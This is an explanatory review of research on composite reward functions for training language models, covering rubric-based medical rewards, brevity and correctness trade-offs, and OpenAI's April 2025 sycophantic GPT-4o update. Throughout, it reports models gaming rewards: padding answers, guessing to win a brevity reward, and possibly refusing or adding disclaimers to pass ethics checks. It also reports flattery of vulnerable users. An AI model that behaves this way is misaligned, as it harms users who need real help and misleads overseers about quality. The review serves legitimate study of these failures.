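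Li and colleagues argue that equal progress is a poor goal when one component has little room to improve. Their method, GAPO, scales both gradients to the same length before finding the shortest average. In the example, this gives (0.5, 0.5), which improves helpfulness four times as fast. On Mistral-7B, MGDA scored 7.34 for helpfulness and 5.94 for harmlessness, while GAPO scored 7.48 and 7.92. To save memory, the researchers used only the gradients of the model's last layer.

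Neither method takes weights from the user, so Li and colleagues added a version that multiplies the rescaled gradients by user-specified weights. They compared it with an ordinary weighted sum of rewards at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The new version usually gave better trade-offs at 0.4 and 0.6, while the ordinary sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Users who strongly prioritize one objective may therefore gain little from rescaling the gradients.

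Chen and colleagues found that balancing can also override the user's weights. They added a correction for conflicts between the gradients to their weighted sum. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the correction favoured the less important component so strongly that it distorted the intended trade-off. They therefore capped each component's share of the correction at the weight the user gave it, so a correction of 0.3 and 0.7 would become 0.3 and 0.2. With helpfulness at 0.8, a GPT-5.1 judge that put harmlessness first preferred their models to both alternatives in every comparison, choosing them 53 to 77 per cent of the time. With helpfulness at 0.2, their models lost some comparisons.

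These methods assume that the problem comes from gradients pointing in opposite directions. In the runs that Lu and Jiang measured, the gradients mostly did not, even for models whose accuracy fell. This may explain why MGDA did reasonably well on helpfulness and harmlessness, while its accuracy in mathematics fell by as much as 0.42 from its peak.

### Fixed weights and moving weights

If the covariances change during training, the weights could change with them. Dynamic reward weighting does this, but in the mathematics test it barely affected final accuracy, which was 0.361 with dynamic weights and 0.359 with fixed equal weights.

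Lu and Jiang based their controller, COVER, on the covariance law. After each batch, it measures each component's covariance with the advantage and updates a moving average. If a component's average is below a target, the controller raises that component's weight in proportion to the shortfall. Unlike the multiplier in *Safe RLHF*, it never lowers a weight, although a component's share of the total shrinks when another weight grows. The table shows the effect of different targets for accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over three runs.

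| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

The improvement from 0.358 to 0.435 required the highest target tested. At targets of 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, as a preset schedule could have done. Without a comparison to such a schedule or to a fixed accuracy weight of about 0.7, the gain can't be credited to the covariance signal.

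Lu and Jiang made a comparison of this kind on the instruction task by taking the average weights that COVER had used and holding them fixed for a whole run. Instruction following was 0.676 with the fixed weights and 0.714 with COVER, which suggests that the timing of the weight changes matters. But helpfulness was higher with the fixed weights, at 0.764 against 0.729, so the result looks more like a different trade-off than a clear win for COVER.

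COVER worked best on gradual declines. In a programming test, it reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, though the outputs were somewhat less concise. It couldn't stop coverage from losing nearly half its value within ten steps in the summarisation test. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45, but a target of 0.20 lowered it to 0.28. With a moving weight, the developer doesn't have to choose the weight but still has to choose the target, and the right target seems to depend on the model.

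The multiplier in *Safe RLHF*, which changes during training, outperformed seven fixed weights in its original test. It helped much less in Li and colleagues' test, where the starting model already met the limit on average. The multiplier fell quickly, and the harmlessness score rose only from 1.78 to 1.83. About 31 per cent of the starting model's responses were harmful, a problem that a limit on each response would have detected but the limit on the average did not.

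### Ethics scores

The harmlessness scores in these experiments came from models trained on annotators' comparisons or, for Lu and Jiang, from a classifier that detects toxic language. None of the experiments used scores from an ethics board or an expert panel. Lu and Jiang's classifier gave the model 0.999 before training began. The score had no room to rise and its covariance with the reward was close to zero, so COVER raised its weight at every step until the weight reached about 71 per cent of the total, but the score didn't change. A developer who watched only the weights would have thought the model was being trained mainly to be safe.

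An ethics component could easily behave this way if failures are rare. If 98 per cent of responses pass the review, there is a 72 per cent chance that all the responses in a group of 16 pass, in which case the component contributes nothing. If exactly one fails, normalising the component gives that response a large negative advantage on ethics, even if the reviewer made a mistake. Answer keys keep such mistakes rare in mathematics and code, but ethics committees often disagree even about a single application.

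It is also unclear whether ethics would be easy to learn, like length, or hard, like correctness. If a refusal always satisfies the reviewer, the model may learn early in training to refuse, whatever the weight on ethics. If reviewers also mark down needless refusals, ethics becomes harder to learn, and its score might be the one that falls. These experiments are a poor guide to how a much larger model would respond, because the largest model trained had 8 billion parameters and results already differed sharply between models of similar size.

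A developer can check part of this before training by having reviewers score a sample of the model's responses and calculating the covariances. In the opening medical example, suppose the model is equally likely to give any of the four answers. The ethics score then has a variance of 0.045, and its covariance is −0.0225 with outcome and −0.0075 with preference. Under the outcome-minded weights (0.6 for outcome, 0.3 for preference and 0.1 for ethics), its covariance with the reward is about −0.011, so the first updates would lower the model's average ethics score. Under the ethics-minded weights (0.3, 0.2 and 0.5), the covariance is about +0.014, and all three scores would rise. If outcome keeps twice the weight of preference, the ethics weight must be above 0.28 for the ethics score to rise.

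## Experiments in which models game the composite

Developers can use covariances to see when training is about to lower one of the components, but not to detect harm to a quality that the composite leaves out or measures badly. To find such harm, researchers train a model on one reward and judge the result by a standard that isn't used in training.

### Early experiments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied reward gaming in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and insulin dosing, and in an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained networks of very different sizes on them and also tracked the true reward. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly once the network reached a certain size.

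In one traffic simulation, a car had to join a busy highway. The true reward favoured short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the highway moving fast but left its passengers stuck.

Four of the nine proxy rewards had the right components but the wrong weights. Only one of these four, which penalised lane changes too little, lowered the true reward as networks grew. Four of the other five, which measured the wrong thing or measured it in too few places, did so. Moderately wrong weights may therefore often be harmless, although one of the three apparently harmless sets, from the Atari game, also lowered the true reward when training went on for longer. In most of the cases that went wrong, the proxy and the true reward were positively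 correlated, so a developer who checked only that correlation would have seen little cause for concern.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied learned preference scores. They replaced people with a "gold" preference model, so that they could measure the true reward at any point. Smaller preference models learned from the gold model's choices, and training then maximised a smaller model's score. The gold score followed a simple curve:

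gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The variable d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the smaller preference model and its data. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold score rises to 1.36 at a divergence of 7.4 and falls back to zero at 55. With a KL penalty, the model reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but the gold score did not measurably improve.

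Later work mostly extended this result. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes combining several preference models, because larger models and more data, which also help, aren't always available. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same curve in methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a reward model. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of preference data to the law and fits its experiments with an R² of 97 to 99 per cent.

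All this work concerns a score that is itself wrong. In a composite, every component could be sensible and the rule for combining them could still cause harm. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 test this directly.

### Weak judges and incomplete rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics, using a weighted sum of the criteria. They compared two automated judges for training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83 per cent of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92 per cent.

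Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge newly counted as satisfied and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and didn't grow. Typical mistakes were accepting half of a two-part requirement or giving credit for something the response only implied. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies such mistakes by planting known biases in a judge and observing how training exploits them.

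A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 0.85 on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance and 2.91 on conciseness.

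Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics leave too much out. They found that 90.2 per cent of the rubric weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6 per cent went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. Training raised the share of "contains" criteria that responses satisfied from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of the other criteria satisfied fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. They acknowledge that this is a correlation. They didn't rewrite the rubrics and retrain, and they trained each configuration only once.

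### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), published in September, starts from the same reversal and puts much of the blame on the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with rubrics of about 30 criteria each. They used GRPO for 300 steps, with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty, and repeated the training three times. They then scored the model on two sets of criteria from HealthBench:

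- Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria written for each conversation. These resemble the training rubrics, and published work usually reports this score.
- Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed were especially important, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The researchers kept these out of training.

Coverage rose steadily from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, so a developer who tracked only coverage would have missed the decline. The model's answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the referral not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. In a repeat of the experiment, it had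 fallen to about 36 after 50 steps.

This happens because a weighted sum lets gains on easy criteria compensate for failures on hard ones. Making a response 10 percentage points more likely to meet a criterion raises the expected reward in proportion to that criterion's weight, however hard the improvement is to achieve. If "recognises the emergency" and "mentions drinking fluids" have equal weights, the same improvement on either adds the same reward, but the first needs clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks and the second needs one sentence. Improvements of the second kind are easier to learn, and there are many more of them.

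The researchers checked this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and scoring them again. On a scale of 0 to 100, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, so an answer could lose that advice, name a relevant item and still score higher. Adding a needless high-risk test changed the reward by 0.3. The effects of the deletion and the added test are no larger than noise, since a harmless paraphrase moved the reward by 1.1.

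### Grouping the criteria

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol. A group counts only if the response meets all of its criteria:

R = (W₁G₁ + … + W_KG_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K)

G is 1 if everything in the group holds and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the criteria's weights. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "presents the situation as non-urgent", which voids the group whatever else the response contains. A language model writes the groups once, before training.

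Grouping changes the incentive even when the weights stay the same. Suppose there are three criteria with a weight of 1 each. The model makes the right triage decision 30 per cent of the time and meets each of two easy criteria 80 per cent of the time, independently. Under a weighted sum, a gain of 0.1 in any of the three probabilities adds 0.1 to the numerator. With grouping, the same gain adds 3 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.07 for an easy criterion and 3 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.19 for the triage decision, which is 2.7 times as much.

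The table shows what happened when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with different versions of the reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
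| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, one criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Changing the composite's weights did not improve appropriateness. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from duplicates and formatting, and penalised needless tests. Halving the limit on response length made answers 42 per cent shorter but barely improved appropriateness, so length alone can't explain the decline.

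Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Giving one overall score for the whole list, the implicit method that Gunjal and colleagues had found better in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did about as well as ProRubric. Partial credit within each group worked as well as all-or-nothing credit, at 36.3. The benefit seems to come from judging related criteria together, and requiring all of them to hold may not be necessary.

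ProRubric still leaves the model 17 points below its untrained version on appropriateness. It adds the scores from its groups together, so points from one group can make up for points lost in another. In one published example, about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, recognising the emergency carries 59 of the 233 points. A response that fails this group but passes the other three still earns 75 per cent of the reward, whereas the veto in *DOCTOR-R1* would give it the lowest possible score for an unsafe turn.

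Two other results suggest that the intensity of training matters too. With a KL penalty of 0.04, the weighted sum reached 49.3 on appropriateness but gained less than two points of coverage. ProRubric with a weaker penalty of 0.01 gave a better compromise, scoring 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. Fine-tuning the model on existing answers that the dataset's makers had selected by rubric score raised appropriateness to 66.3 and did as well as ProRubric on the main HealthBench score. Imitating answers that a rubric favours was safer here than maximising the rubric, though the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam.

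### Missing criteria or a faulty sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents its results as a correction to Mahmoud and colleagues, because changing only the aggregation changed the outcome. But the same experiments also support their explanation. The researchers added the same criterion to every rubric: the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum unchanged, this recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did. Adding the criterion to ProRubric brought the total recovery to 17.1 points, 61 per cent of the loss.

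The researchers don't count the extra criterion as part of their method, because it covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. That is a fair reason not to advertise the result, but the result is also what Mahmoud and colleagues would predict, that a model neglects a missing quality less once it is added to the rubric. Failure clauses are also partly new criteria, since they name faults, such as delaying urgent care, that the original list may not have penalised. The two explanations look complementary, and about two fifths of the loss remains after both remedies.

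Errors by the training judge may account for some of what remains. For 27.5 per cent of the physicians' criteria, a model from the same family as the training judge accepted the untrained model's answers and the main evaluation model rejected them. After training on the weighted sum, that share rose to about 45 per cent. This increase resembles the growing exploitation that Mahmoud and colleagues measured with a weak judge.

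Language models scored all the answers in both studies. The main evaluator in the clinical study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians on a separate test, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Its agreement was lowest on how long and detailed a response should be, which is close to the quality at issue (0.45, against 0.57 for the average physician). The size of the decline also depends on the evaluator. Appropriateness fell by 28 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but by 8 when scored by the model from the training judge's family. The direction is well supported, because two evaluators from different families also preferred the untrained model's medical answers when they saw no rubric. But no clinician has confirmed that the answers became more dangerous, and the study tested only single replies, whereas a real consultation would include follow-up questions.

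### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

To compare domains, the researchers scored responses to 200 prompts in each domain on four general criteria: whether the response answers the main request first, fits the person's situation, avoids needless material and separates what is known from what is uncertain. They also measured how much the weighted-sum reward rose when they added material to the untrained model's answers.

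| Domain | Change after training on the sum | Change after training with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Appropriateness fell furthest in medicine, where a model can earn reward both by inserting terms and by adding real but unrequested content. Science rubrics require things like a derivation, which a model can't supply by naming a topic, but extra correct material still earned reward. Grouping the science criteria without rewording them helped little, and only the rewritten ProRubric groups made a clear difference.

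It is debatable whether training made the science answers worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers almost every time when it compared whole responses, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 90 per cent of decided cases. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two evaluators seem to weigh those qualities differently. Completeness may be the main goal of a literature review. Consistent with this, ProRubric did slightly worse than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage.

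The improvement in the writing domain has no good explanation yet. Extra material earned almost as much reward there as in medicine, so the incentive measured before training didn't predict the result. The rubrics also differ, with 7.5 criteria per question in science and 27 to 32 in the other domains. Four domains are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

### The easier reward wins

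Rubrics have dozens of criteria and fallible judges, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the aggregation rule. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (October 2026), Li, Woo and colleagues reduced the problem to two pass-or-fail rewards that a program can check. The primary reward is for the main task, such as giving a correct answer, and the auxiliary reward is for something desirable but secondary, such as brevity.

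Their theoretical model allows three kinds of behaviour:

- The null behaviour earns neither reward.
- The auxiliary-favouring behaviour always earns the auxiliary reward, and earns the primary one as well with probability η.
- The primary-favouring behaviour earns both with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ.

η measures how compatible the goals are, and a low ρ means that the main task is hard. Suppose η is 0.1, ρ is 0.9 and the composite adds the two rewards. The auxiliary-favouring behaviour averages 1 + 0.1 = 1.10. The primary-favouring behaviour averages 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.01. The gap of 0.09 is (1 − η) × (1 − ρ), so it disappears only when the goals are fully compatible or the main task never fails.

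The theorem covers every symmetric rule, meaning one whose total stays the same when the two scores are swapped. It assumes that the rule gives a higher reward for one success than for none and never lowers the reward for an extra success. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO training ends with the auxiliary-favouring behaviour, wherever it starts. In one calculation, the model began with a 45 per cent chance of the primary-favouring behaviour and a 5 per cent chance of the auxiliary-favouring one. Training first strengthened the primary-favouring behaviour, then replaced it with the other.

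Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the true priorities. If correctness deserves a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, the true reward in the example is 0.83 for the primary-favouring behaviour and 0.19 for the other, so training picks the much worse behaviour. If both goals matter equally, it picks the right one. The proof also greatly simplifies training by using a single prompt and replacing each random update with its average. It doesn't establish how quickly training reaches the final behaviour, which took about 10,000 updates in the example.

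### Brevity against correctness

To test the prediction, Li and colleagues trained models on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps. One auxiliary reward went to any response under 200 tokens, which is compatible with correctness because short correct solutions exist. Another went to any negative final answer. This signal was deliberately bad, since only about 5 per cent of the problems have negative answers. The table gives pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct.

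| Reward | Brevity, 4B model: pass@4 | Average tokens | Correct and short | Negative answers, 1.7B model: pass@4 | Negative answers, 4B model: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% | 0.040 | 0.616 |
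| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Moving multiplier | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% | 0.494 | 0.632 |

When trained on an equally weighted sum of correctness and brevity, Qwen3-4B stopped reasoning and guessed an answer in about nine tokens. It still beat the untrained model, probably because the untrained model often hit the 512-token limit before finishing. The fair comparison is with the model trained on correctness alone, which scored 0.634, compared with 0.220 for the one trained on the sum.

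Normalising each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, gave 0.217, even though the method had protected accuracy in the translation test by Ichihara and colleagues. The method corrects for differences in spread between the rewards, but the problem here is that they differ in difficulty. A KL penalty of 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse, and with a penalty of 1 the model didn't learn.

The moving multiplier required at least half of the responses to earn the auxiliary reward and reduced the weight on that reward once they did. The weight fell to zero within about twenty steps. From then on the model trained on correctness alone, but it never went back to reasoning, probably because it no longer produced any worked solutions for training to reinforce. Removing a bad weight may therefore not undo its effects.

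Programming experiments gave similar results. Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.593 when trained on correctness alone, but 0.350 when trained on an equal sum of correctness and an auxiliary reward for fast programs. Pass@4 dropped to 0.108 when only programs that exited almost immediately could earn the speed reward.

### How a small weight disappears

The natural response is to give brevity a small weight, but GRPO can cancel it, as it can with the retrieval bonus in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a hard problem, all of them wrong. One is short and earns 0.1, and the other seven earn nothing. The mean reward is 0.0125, and the standard deviation, this time dividing by the number of responses, is 0.0331. The short answer's advantage is

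(0.1 − 0.0125) / 0.0331 = 2.65

With a weight of 0.001, the mean and the standard deviation both shrink by a factor of 100, so the advantage is still 2.65. In general, if K of n responses earn only the auxiliary reward and the rest earn nothing, each of the K has an advantage of √((n − K) / K), regardless of the weight. For one in eight, this is √7. If instead one of the eight responses were correct and none were brief, the correct one would get the same advantage, so training reinforces the short wrong guess as strongly as it would a rare correct solution.

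The weight matters again once a group contains a correct response. If one response is long and correct, one is short and wrong, and six earn nothing, the rewards are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The advantages are then +2.63, −0.08 and −0.42, so training slightly discourages the short guess. A small weight therefore keeps training from rewarding short guesses on problems the model sometimes solves, but not on those it never solves. The untrained 1.7B model has a pass@4 of 0.140 on the test problems. At that rate, at least 72 per cent of groups of eight would contain no correct response.

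When the reward for negative answers had a weight of 0.1, the 1.7B model collapsed and ended up giving negative answers 99.9 per cent of the time. The 4B model did not collapse at the same weight, and its pass@4 was 0.616. Starting accuracy can't explain the difference, because the 4B model began with the lower score. It may have avoided collapse by learning to solve the problems quickly enough. Li and colleagues also tried weights up to 0.5 on the 1.7B model and found that a lower weight only delayed the collapse.

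The success on the 4B model might not last through longer training, because a weight that works for 500 steps could fail by 1,000. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the equal sum matched correctness-only training for most of the run and then collapsed, ending with an accuracy of 0.044 instead of 0.708.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation would keep the short guess's advantage at 0.0875 in the first example. Without that division, training in the theoretical model favours the primary behaviour whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below ρ. Li and colleagues tested this version of GRPO on language models only with equal weights, and training also collapsed. It is still unknown whether this version would prevent collapse at a weight of 0.1 in practice.

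### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Trust-Anchored Gating removes the reward for auxiliary success alone. With two rewards, it is

R = primary × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

In the main experiments λ = 1, so a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. Liu and colleagues used a similar gate, giving credit for length only to correct answers. Li and colleagues prove that in their two-reward model the gate leads to the behaviour that favours the primary task, whatever the starting point and for any positive λ, provided the primary task is sometimes achievable and the two goals aren't perfectly compatible.

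On Qwen3-4B, the gate reached a pass@4 of 0.581 with responses 44 per cent shorter than under correctness-only training. It also worked with the negative-answer reward and in both programming tests. However, it has a drawback, which varied between models. On Llama-3.1-8B, a gated reward for very short answers lowered single-attempt accuracy from 0.766 to 0.627. The equal sum and the minimum didn't collapse on that model and ended with accuracy in a similar range.

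A simpler idea is to ignore the auxiliary reward at random. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each group of responses on a random part of the rubric, so that a model can't rely on one template. When Li and colleagues adapted this to their two rewards, it protected accuracy in only one of four main tests. However, their version dropped the only auxiliary reward half the time, which is a harsh test for a method designed for long lists of criteria.

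### Why a joint requirement helped in one study and failed in the other

The minimum of two pass-or-fail rewards is 1 only when both are 1, which is the same "all must hold" rule that ProRubric applies within a group. Grouping improved the medical model, but Qwen3-4B trained with the minimum ended up guessing in nine tokens. Most of this difference comes from the rewards for each possible outcome.

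| Answer | Equal sum, halved | 0.9 and 0.1 | Minimum | Gate with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The minimum gives no reward for short wrong answers, but it also gives none for long correct ones. A model that has just learned to solve a problem in 300 tokens gets nothing, while a lucky guess gets the full reward, and guesses in this test were right about a fifth of the time. Although the minimum rewards only answers that are both correct and short, training on it produced such answers just 20.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.2 per cent under the gate. The gate rewards correctness first, so the model can learn correct solutions and then shorten them.

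When the minimum included the reward for negative answers, about 95 per cent of the problems had no answer that could earn any reward.

ProRubric avoids both problems. The criteria in a group describe one stage of a good consultation, so a good answer can meet all of them, and a response that fails one group can still earn credit for another. When the researchers put every criterion into a single group, about two thirds of the sets of eight responses received identical rewards, so the model could learn nothing from those sets. Appropriateness was unchanged at 36.9, but coverage was lower, at 33.5. A joint requirement seems safest when the criteria belong together and the model can already meet them all some of the time.

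### When ethics is the easy component

A gate works only if someone knows which goal comes first. Li and colleagues try to identify that goal by training the model briefly on each reward alone and choosing the reward that moves it least from its starting version. They reason that rewards with shortcuts produce strange new behaviour. Correctness moved the model least in every pairing they tested, and the other rewards moved it 2.8 to 23 times as far. They caution that a small movement doesn't guarantee that a reward matches the true goal, and their method can't handle two goals of equal priority.

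None of these experiments trained a model on an ethics-review score, but their results suggest that a model could learn to game such a score if it were easy to satisfy superficially, for example by adding a stock disclaimer or declining to answer.

If a refusal always passes the ethics check and a correct diagnosis is hard, ethics is the easier reward to earn, as brevity was in mathematics. Giving ethics a small weight might not stop the model from learning to refuse. When all eight responses to a case miss the diagnosis and only one, a refusal, passes the ethics check, the refusal gets an advantage of 2.65 at any positive weight. The model could therefore refuse most often on the hardest cases, where patients may most need careful help.

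A developer who uses a gate must choose whether the outcome or ethics comes first, and neither study can settle that choice. If the outcome comes first, an unethical success earns 0.5 at λ = 1 and an ethical failure earns 0, a ranking many ethics reviewers would reject. If ethics comes first, a model can get every response through the gate by adding a disclaimer that satisfies the check. Every response then gets the same ethics score, so the model trains on outcomes alone while its ethics score looks perfect. Measuring how much training changes the model doesn't settle the choice either, because appending a disclaimer changes a model very little and refusing everything changes it a great deal.

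The editing test from the clinical study is an easy way to check in advance whether a model could game the ethics score. A developer can take ordinary answers, add a disclaimer to some, remove a necessary question about consent from others, and have the ethics judge score them again. If the disclaimer raises the score and the missing question doesn't lower it, the judge's criteria need revision before anyone chooses a weight for the ethics score.

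## What happened in deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers compared models trained with different rewards. Companies rarely publish such comparisons for the chatbots they sell, so most evidence from deployed systems comes from explanations that developers write after a fault appears. One of the most detailed explanations covers a ChatGPT update in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

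On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) gives the example of a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

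OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that the company trains these models using reinforcement learning with many reward signals. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI states that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behaviour. This is a composite reward, though the company doesn't give the rule that combines the signals.

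The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so OpenAI considered this signal useful, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment is that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

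Adding a component to a reward function can weaken an existing one even if the existing one's weight doesn't change. Suppose someone asks about a risky business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal keeps a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal gets a weight of w, the flattering answer earns the higher total reward once w exceeds one third, because its 0.6 lead on the thumbs signal then outweighs its 0.2 deficit on the primary signal. By Lu and Jiang's covariance law, training could then lower the primary score despite its larger weight. The theorem in *Multi-Reward Hacking* suggests a further risk if pleasing people is easier to learn than helping them. OpenAI hasn't published the data needed to check either explanation.

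OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its launch evaluations tracked it. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

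The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures in these tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to get more thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers haven't improved.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

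### How strong the explanation is

OpenAI doesn't disclose the weights, the number of signals or any ablations, which are training runs that each leave out one change to find its effect. Separating the effects of the three changes it names would take eight models, one for each combination, and a measure of sycophancy to compare them. OpenAI had tested the changes separately and each had looked beneficial, but it had no test for sycophancy, so we can't tell from those results whether one change was enough to cause the problem. OpenAI also says that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect.

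According to Georgetown Law, the OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin also mentioned a cause outside the reward, writing that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. Both the message and the reward may have contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much each did.

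OpenAI's account of a weakened primary signal is plausible and fits the experiments with conflicting rewards. But it is still an early assessment, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the cause. Georgetown Law goes beyond the evidence in stating that OpenAI applied heavier weights to user satisfaction. OpenAI reported that one signal was added and another was weakened, which would shift the balance between them, but it gave no figures.

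### Expert review as a release decision

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more attention to hands-on testing, an optional trial phase for users, and announcements that explain each update's known limitations. It didn't say whether it would keep the thumbs signal. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

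The testers' doubts make it unclear where expert judgement belongs. If experts score individual responses as a component of the reward, the model gets specific guidance throughout training. But high scores on other components can offset a low expert score, and the model may learn to win the experts' approval without giving better responses.

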